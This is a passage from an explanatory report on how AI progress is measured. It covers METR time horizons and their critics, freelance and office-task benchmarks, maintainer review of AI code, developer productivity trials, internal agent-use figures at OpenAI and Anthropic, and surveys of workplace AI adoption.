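Witkin argues that such errors distort the trend as well, because specialists would save more time on long tasks than on short ones. Kwa's answer is that METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but 18 times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. The true range would then be a factor of 10,000 / 18, or about 556. That is 9.1 doublings instead of 13.3, so a measured doubling time of seven months would really be

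7 × 13.3 / 9.1 ≈ 10.2 months

Progress would be slower but still exponential. The recent trend is less certain because it depends on the longest tasks, whose times are mostly estimates.

Witkin also correctly notes that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times, but ErnestScribbler found that including it barely changes the doubling time.

A reader of Transformer, which published the article, objected that METR had since found similar trends outside software. Witkin replied that the other benchmarks share METR's faults, since many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses and AI companies train hard for all of them. The time horizons do differ in length between fields. Kwa reports that those in mathematics are close to those in software, while those for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter.

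 Overall, Witkin's criticisms do more damage to the time horizons of individual models than to the claim that models have improved quickly.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded to METR's estimate for Claude Mythos in May 2026. He granted that Mythos was very good at coding but objected that a 50% success rate does not account for reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. Kwa largely agrees. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds more than 98% of the time. METR's defenders can point to the similar trend in 80% time horizons, but METR reads both figures off the same curve, so they are not fully independent.

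Marcus also notes that the chart covers only software, and that real engineers may oversee projects for months or years. Kwa concedes this too, since METR's tasks are self-contained and most months-long work involves other people. Marcus adds that much of the recent gain probably came from tools around the model, such as programs that run and check code. That matters for forecasting what another trillion dollars spent on chips would achieve, but it matters less to an employer, who gets the model and the tools together.

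Marcus compares people who extend METR's line indefinitely to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects the doubling to continue until college. Kwa likewise calls speculation about months-long time horizons "fraught". Marcus's comparison doesn't show when growth will slow, but he did make one prediction that others could check. He predicted that Mythos would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid freelance work.

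### How a test can underrate AI

Tests can also make AI look worse than it is. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The same GPT-6 Astra model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, according to Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

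Better instructions are sometimes enough to fix a model's mistakes. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found stray black squares in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks. A prompt telling the model to check its work and look at the finished pages removed the squares and raised its win rate with human judges by five percentage points.

Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, are flawed, so even a perfect programmer might not score above 90% or 95%. Scores also depend on time limits and available software. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents to attempt the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software.

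Fixing such problems gives a fairer picture of what the newest models can do, but it makes scores harder to compare over time. If the tools improve between two tests, the score can rise even though the model is the same.

### Paid freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. They include product animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis. An AI agent receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours. All but ten of the projects are private, which makes it harder for companies to train on them.

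The index is not a random sample of remote work. The researchers excluded projects that required conversation with a client and work that evaluators couldn't easily judge in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The remaining projects lean towards visual work, which language models are generally weak at.

| Date | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent tested | 2.5% |
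| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave it as 16.1%. The November result comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a difference of about one project out of 240. Marcus's prediction looked good in July, when no model had reached 20%, although Mythos was not among those tested. Four months later, Fable 5.2 scored twice that 20%.

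Better tools account for some of the rise. By July, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised their work and sent it back for revision. But Brand and Burnham report that Opus 4.5 scored only 4% after an earlier round of upgrades, so better conditions alone were not enough. In July, Fable 5 also scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 under similar conditions, though its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run. The Fable 5.2 result needs a little more caution because Anthropic's product page doesn't name the graders.

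The Center also tested whether an AI could replace the human evaluators. It adjusted an automated judge to match people's verdicts on earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave it 8.3%. In this test, automatic scoring overstated both the model's success rate and the speed of progress, implying a nearly sixfold improvement over the earlier models instead of the 2.5-fold improvement that people found.

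In GPT-5.5's bathroom design, for example, the attractive picture came from an image generator, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software.

### Office tasks

GDPval gives a much more favourable picture. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for medical equipment or writing a report on an insurance claim. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human's without being told which is which. In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By mid-2026, OpenAI had reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

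In February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the best scores at 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks meant to measure economically valuable work. They attribute the difference partly to the index's longer freelance projects and partly to models' weakness with images and video. The second explanation now looks better, since the Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as projects got longer. METR's method depends on such a fall, so it would not work there. A third benchmark, APEX-Agents, has tasks from law, banking and consulting, with irrelevant files mixed in. Its best score in February was 30%.

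GDPval gives models precise instructions and the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context. The expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. They could also sometimes guess which work came from an AI, for example because Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) consider GDPval's trend more meaningful than its level and give less weight to results that companies publish about their own models. In GDPval's favour, the first published ranking put a competitor's model ahead of those from OpenAI, which created the benchmark.

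### Do economic benchmarks measure anything different?

If models that do well on science questions nearly always do well on office tasks, a separate economic benchmark adds little. Zhu (August 2026) examined this in *One Capability or Many?*, using scores from a public leaderboard. The study compared 12 benchmarks, four of which, including GDPval, imitate paid work or tool use. It had complete results for 96 model configurations, each consisting of one model at one reasoning setting.

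Zhu's first test used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. Newer models tend to do better on everything, so Zhu adjusted for release date and checked whether the economic benchmarks still formed a group of their own. They did not. One general factor dominated the results, and any second factor was weak enough that it could have been due to chance.

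In the second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first using a simple average and then three separate factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in economic scores and the three factors explained 81%, so by this test a single measure of ability does leave out some information useful for prediction.

The tests disagree because they require different amounts of evidence. A separate factor must account for much of the shared variation, and 96 configurations is a small sample for detecting one, but even a small improvement in accuracy is enough to pass the prediction test. The improvement was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, so whatever the average misses is not specific to economic work. The improvement disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these were less accurate overall.

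The 77% is probably the most useful number for judging the speed of progress, because it indicates that models that improve on other benchmarks usually improve on economic ones too. The eleven predictors included the other economic benchmarks, which may have raised the figure. But Zhu compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so the study can't show whether any of them predict how well AI does in a real job.

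### Would anyone accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified uses real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code change passes a set of automated tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from three projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

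The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so that accepting 34% of a model's changes would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automated tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. The models had only one attempt, though, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after feedback.

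On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their code than when automated tests did. The evidence that this gap was growing is weaker. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from automated tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only record-setting models, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower rate. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the study can't show how often maintainers would reject code from the models of late 2026.

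In February 2026, OpenAI argued that leaked answers and poor test design had made SWE-bench Verified a bad measure of frontier progress (reported in Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

### Timing developers with and without AI

In METR's best-known trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). METR thinks this result is slightly less surprising given that code can pass tests without satisfying maintainers. Much better agents have since replaced the tools in the trial, so the result is now useful mainly as history. But it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

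METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025. METR recruited 57 developers, including 10 from the first trial. They listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

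By then, many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the last two. Across all ten, AI saves 22% of the time, but if the developer keeps the last two tasks out of a trial, the measured saving is only 5%.

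The trial had other problems too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Others were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR concluded that AI probably saved more time than the data showed, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much.

Summaries of the trial soon sounded more confident. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said the data suggested "material acceleration", although it also called the method unreliable. Bowley complained that people were citing the trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost. TFD's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation,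 but no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

### A lower level, but how steep a rise?

Exam-style scores suggest a higher level of capability than tests of real work do. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier but completed only about a fifth of the freelance projects it was given to a professional standard.

AI has improved at freelance work at least as fast as on METR's tasks, though from a much lower starting level. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success rose from about 0.026 to about 0.7 between October 2025 and November 2026, a factor of about 27. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 implies that each doubling of the time horizon multiplies the odds on a given task by about 1.5. At one doubling every 131 days, the odds would rise by a factor of 3.4 in 13 months. The two sets of tasks are too different for an exact comparison,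 and better tools contributed to the rise on the index. But the best model's odds nearly quadrupled from July to November, after most of the known upgrades.

Progress looks slower when AI only assists a person. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short work tasks to do with one of 13 models or without AI. Each year of model progress reduced the time they needed by about 8%. More computing power improved the quality of the models' work alone, but the quality of people's work with them stayed flat across model generations. Participants had only a basic chat window, and the gains were smaller on tasks that involved several steps with other software. The trial is therefore weak evidence about today's agents, but it suggests that a company whose staff consult a chatbot could see much slower progress than one that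 hands whole projects to AI.

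## What do records from inside AI companies show?

Trials take months to run and write up, so companies have usually replaced the tested models by the time the results appear. The companies' own records are more current, because AI researchers use the newest models, including unreleased ones, for real work, and their employers can log every session. If AI is speeding up AI research, the first signs should appear in those logs.

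Outsiders can rarely check these records. The companies decide what to measure and publish, and they sell the agents that the figures show to be useful. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, in what could be the biggest offering ever, when METR's assessment of the company came out, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But companies can also have reasons to play acceleration down, since it may trigger their own safety commitments or attract regulators. METR found that the public version of a risk report Anthropic released in August "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

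### OpenAI's agents

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. As evidence, it published data on how its research staff use coding agents. Before June, the agents' total running time was still shorter than the time people worked. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour. In October they ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). (The August figure is per human workday, so the two aren't quite comparable.)

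Heavy users probably account for much of that time. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts October use at $2,400 a day for the median researcher and $23,000 a day for one at the 90th percentile. Both figures are based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs are presumably lower.

An agent that spends eight hours failing also adds a full workday to the total. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time produces 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot. News coverage exaggerated some of the softer evidence. OpenAI wrote that several teams had seen attendance fall at sessions where they help colleagues with technical problems, and that one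 team had stopped holding them. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped.

Success rates are more useful than running times. In its November post, OpenAI estimated that in October, agents working without help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

For similar figures in OpenAI's September post, an AI agent classified sessions by outcome and by how long the task would have taken a person. Relying on an AI to judge outcomes is a weak point, because AI judges can be too lenient. On freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety's automated judge overstated one model's success rate by more than a factor of two. OpenAI's classifier had an easier job, since the figures included only sessions whose outcome it could determine.

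In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting all of these successes as the agents' own work would overstate how many the agents completed alone by more than a factor of two.

The averages cover very different kinds of work. The table combines rates from the November post, as reported by Infobae, TechRadar and iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026).

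| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Some of these are broad categories and others are single tasks, and differences in length may explain part of the spread. Still, it is striking that programming is at the bottom, since benchmarks suggest it is one of AI's strengths. This may be partly because benchmark programs are small and self-contained, whereas OpenAI's serving code has to work with the rest of a very large system.

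OpenAI warned that success rates may have risen partly because researchers changed what they delegated. Once people learn which jobs agents do badly, they stop delegating those jobs, and the success rate rises even if the model stays the same. People who come to trust agents may instead give them harder jobs, which lowers the rate. OpenAI saw a shift towards longer and higher-level tasks between January and August. Comparing tasks of the same length removes some of the effect of these changes in delegation, but tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty.

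Planning remained a tiny part of what agents did, and people still supplied most of the important ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers who led pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of these researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that a person came up with the main idea, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are recollections from a small group, but they suggest that Codex's part in developing pretraining ideas grew within a few months.

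### Anthropic's code and its employees' estimates

Much of what Anthropic has published is about code. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That share doesn't show how much faster the work went, because engineers still direct Claude and review what it writes.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the October filing, code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may be based on different ways of counting code, but a more than fivefold rise in one quarter is a good reason not to use code as a measure of research. Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and METR (2026) considers it hard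 to infer research productivity from code output at all.

Thomas Kwa of METR thinks the eightfold figure is informative anyway. In a July note listed in METR's *Notes*, he argued that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies that coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect judging its own role. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. That date may be too early if researchers handed over the easiest work first.

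Employees' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have risen steeply. In 2025 wunan, a commenter on LessWrong, noted that heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported being a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3 times as productive. In October 2026 users of the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

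METR treats the October figure as very weak evidence because employees answered informal Slack polls without much thought. In May METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and for the framing and coarseness of its questions. A survey about an early version of Mythos had only 18 respondents, four of whom thought the model could replace a junior researcher after three months of work on the tools around it.

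The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed them down, so a reported factor of 12 could be far too high. The rise over time would be more believable than the level if employees had always exaggerated by the same factor, but different people answered each time, and they may have compared themselves with different baselines.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

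Suppose a researcher spends ten days on an experiment: four writing code, three waiting for a model to train, and three deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If agents make the coding eight times faster, it takes half a day and the whole experiment takes 6.5 days. The researcher then works about 1.54 times as fast (10 / 6.5).

If coding becomes 45 times faster instead, it takes about two hours and the experiment takes 6.09 days, for a speed-up of 1.64. Even instant code would leave six days of other work, so the speed-up could never exceed 1.67. In general, if a share *s* of the time goes on work that AI makes *k* times faster, then

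overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. It also shows how individual employees could be 12 times as productive at a company that is only twice as fast. With *k* = 12, the overall speed-up reaches 2 when *s* is about 0.55, meaning that AI speeds up a little over half of the process twelvefold and the rest, such as waiting for chips, takes as long as before.

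The calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same steps in the same order. In practice they can run several experiments at once, or try an idea that was previously too much trouble to code. If there are enough chips, this makes the true gain larger than the calculated one. But the extra experiments are probably less promising than the ones researchers would have run anyway. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort, and computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

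OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. iXBT reports that the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If the answer about the team is taken literally, six people with the agents are worth ten without them, so each person is worth about 1.7 times as much. That is much less than the number of agent workdays might suggest. The question was hypothetical, but to answer it people had to weigh the agents against something else they valued, which they don't have to do when asked about productivity.

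### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Because agent hours and code are poor guides, METR looked at how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute, efficiency and spending on agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for such assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

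The main result was that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that progress had become roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

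Part of the speed-up may come from a slow starting period. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. METR's comparison period includes about six months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. A company that matched those rates would have averaged about 11.5 points a year over that period. If it then continued at 14, it would appear to have sped up by a factor of 1.2, although its rate had not changed since 2024. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow.

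OpenAI's records suggest a smaller acceleration. On its internal version of the index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. This is 17% above Epoch's rate for the whole field. The two companies use different versions of the index and different baselines, so Anthropic is not necessarily moving faster than OpenAI. But a doubling at Anthropic is not enough to show a doubling across the field.

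There are also reasons to take METR's result seriously. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and neither had Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate also did not shrink as new models arrived. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure because it added newer, unreleased models.

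METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, progress without AI's help would still have been about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, though not faster growth in training compute. Employees said AI was mostly helping them with their research and had made few fully independent contributions so far.

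Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. This was unusual in METR's work with AI companies. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that METR pointed out.

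Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in the statement that ETV Bharat printed. He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible, but it also suits Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to share. METR's reputation is a better reason to trust its honesty than its interpretation of the evidence. Its own researchers disagreed about what that evidence meant, so they might have learned something from outside critics.

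The missing evidence matters most for forecasts. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it is not confident in that conclusion. METR sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. Naam argued the opposite in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Both could be right about the present, because AI can double the speed of research while people still do the parts that keep it going.

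### Are internal time horizons only minutes long?

METR's result is based on benchmarks, which Naam argues have become a very bad guide to research work. He used success rates from OpenAI's November post and the document Google published with its Gemini 4 Argon model to estimate how long a task each company's agents could complete 80% of the time. He compared that with the time horizon implied by the same model's ECI score. The benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one based on internal success rates at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google.

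Naam calculates a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September, and comparing the companies with that frontier raises the ratios to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If that is right, people who expect AI to take over months of research soon are starting their forecasts from too long a horizon.

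OpenAI's success rates can provide a rough check. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour range is 5.7 hours, which is exactly one doubling. October's success rates were 46% and 35%, so METR's equation gives

β = ln(0.46 / 0.54) − ln(0.35 / 0.65) ≈ 0.46

This puts the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's agents at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12 minutes, and their 50% horizon at about 2.2 hours, roughly eight times as long. So his internal figure is reasonable, but it describes only what agents do very reliably.

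One of the three objections Naam lists to his own comparison is that the ECI may be a poor way to estimate a time horizon. This seems to be a serious problem, because 26.7 hours is an extrapolation into a range where METR doesn't trust even its direct measurements. If we start instead from METR's first 80% estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was 27 minutes in November 2025, and assume that the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would be about two hours by 1 September 2026. That is ten times OpenAI's internal figure instead of 133 times. This is an extrapolation too, and it could easily be too low, but it shows that the size of Naam's gap depends heavily on how he fills in the missing measurements.

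Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses almost no Anthropic data because the company has published so little of comparable quality. A large lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, where the benchmark figure comes from the frontier as a whole, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's internal results with the same model's benchmark scores.

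Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or forget to give it a file it needs, whereas METR's tasks are meant to be solvable. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the success rates on the rest would be 57.5% and about 44%, which would raise the 80% horizon from 16 to 44 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of two or three, but not for a factor of 33 unless they were much more common.

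Without a human comparison, it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the agents and how much from the difficulty of delegating research. In METR's review, maintainers accepted even human-written code only 68% of the time. A skilled colleague who received the same instructions as OpenAI's agents, and could not ask questions, might also fail quite often.

Naam also claims the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict. Applying the same rough method to the rates for March and October gives mixed results.

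| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's seven-month trend since 2019 but slower than its 131-day trend since 2023. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which supports Naam. But the estimate of 16 minutes is far below the two-to-eight-hour range it is based on. If agents had done worse on the longer tasks in October, completing 31% instead of 35%, the fitted curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have doubled to 32 minutes.

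## What do adoption, productivity and jobs data show?

OpenAI's median researcher runs agents that would cost an outside customer $2,400 a day. Most people use far less AI at work, if they use any. Published survey estimates of how many use it range from under 10% to 88% for 2025 alone.

### Who counts as a user?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data on the field, puts the share of organisations that used AI in 2025 at 88%. A year earlier it was 78%, according to Siemens' *Stanford's 2026 AI Index* (2026). The figure counts any reported use. AI Accelerator Institute's *The age of AI evangelism is over* gives the example of a single employee asking ChatGPT a question over lunch, and adds that the use of agents is still in single digits in nearly every business function.

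PwC (2025) surveyed nearly 50,000 workers in 48 economies and found that only 14% used generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) every day, though 54% had used AI for their job in the previous 12 months. This doesn't contradict Stanford's figure, because daily use by individual workers is a stricter measure. If ten people in a company of 1,000 use AI daily, the whole company counts towards Stanford's figure, but only those ten people count towards PwC's 14%.

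The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. It used to ask whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, so a bakery that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT could reasonably have said no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions". According to the Economic Innovation Group, 10% of firms said yes to the old question in September and 17.3% to the new one in November.

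These figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. Allen's Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), reports that firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. If all of them used AI and no smaller firm did, adoption would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% counted by employment. The actual gap is smaller. Using Census data from the winter of 2025–26, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

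In a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, firms that used AI employed 78% of the workforce. Weighting by employment only partly explains why this figure is so high, because counting each firm equally still gives 69%. Large firms make up a far greater share of the sample than of the economy, and the question listed robotics and autonomous vehicles as AI technologies. Allen adds that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report using AI.

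Gallup, the polling company, asks employees about their own use of AI. Kemp (2026) reports in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* that 52% use AI in their role, but that includes people who do so only a few times a year.

| What counts as a yes | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation reports any use of AI (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 88% |
| US firm uses any of seven AI technologies, weighted by employment (Atlanta Fed, in Allen) | November 2025 | 78% |
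| US employee uses AI at least a few times a year (Kemp) | Second quarter of 2026 | 52% |
| US worker says yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (Allen) | November 2025 | 41% |
| US firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks (Economic Innovation Group) | November 2025 | 17% |
| US employee uses AI daily (Kemp) | Second quarter of 2026 | 15% |
| Worker in one of 48 economies uses generative AI daily (PwC) | 2025 | 14% |
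| US firm used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks (Economic Innovation Group) | September 2025 | 10% |

The choice of respondents can matter as much as the question. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of 2,473 small-business owners surveyed by Goldman Sachs used AI. All of them had been through the bank's training programme. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce found 66% among small businesses. The Census Bureau's figure is around 20%, although its sample also consists mostly of small firms, because most firms are small. Owners who have been through the Goldman Sachs programme are presumably more ambitious than the average small-business owner, but even among them, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

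### Has adoption levelled off?

To judge how fast adoption is growing, we need answers to the same question at two dates. Joining the old Census series to the new one would show adoption rising by nearly three-quarters in two months, when little had changed except the wording of the question.

The choice of dates can also affect whether a survey shows AI use as flat or growing quickly. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used data up to the autumn of 2025 to argue that corporate adoption was stagnating. Some of its evidence came from a tracker run by Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis and colleagues. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of working-age adults who used generative AI every day at work rose only from 12.1% to 12.6%. Allen used the same tracker, but compared November 2024 with November 2025 and found that daily use had grown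 by about a third, from 9.1% to 12%. Mint and Allen may have defined the population slightly differently.

Newer data suggest that AI use is growing. Gallup found that 8% of workers used AI daily in mid-2025 and 15% in the second quarter of 2026. TechInformed reports that the Census figure for businesses reached just over 21% in that quarter. This is close to what businesses had predicted six months earlier. Businesses don't expect a sudden jump, though. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20% and 23% of them expected to be using AI within six months.

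Nearly doubling in a year is fast for a working habit. But at the rate METR found for models since 2023, the time horizon of the best models grows almost sevenfold in a year, so people who follow adoption will see much slower progress than people who follow METR. Like benchmark scores, adoption rates can't exceed 100%. They also miss changes in how much each person uses AI. An accountant who asked a chatbot one question a day in 2025 and keeps three agents running all day in 2026 counts as one daily user in both years.

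### Why the effects come later

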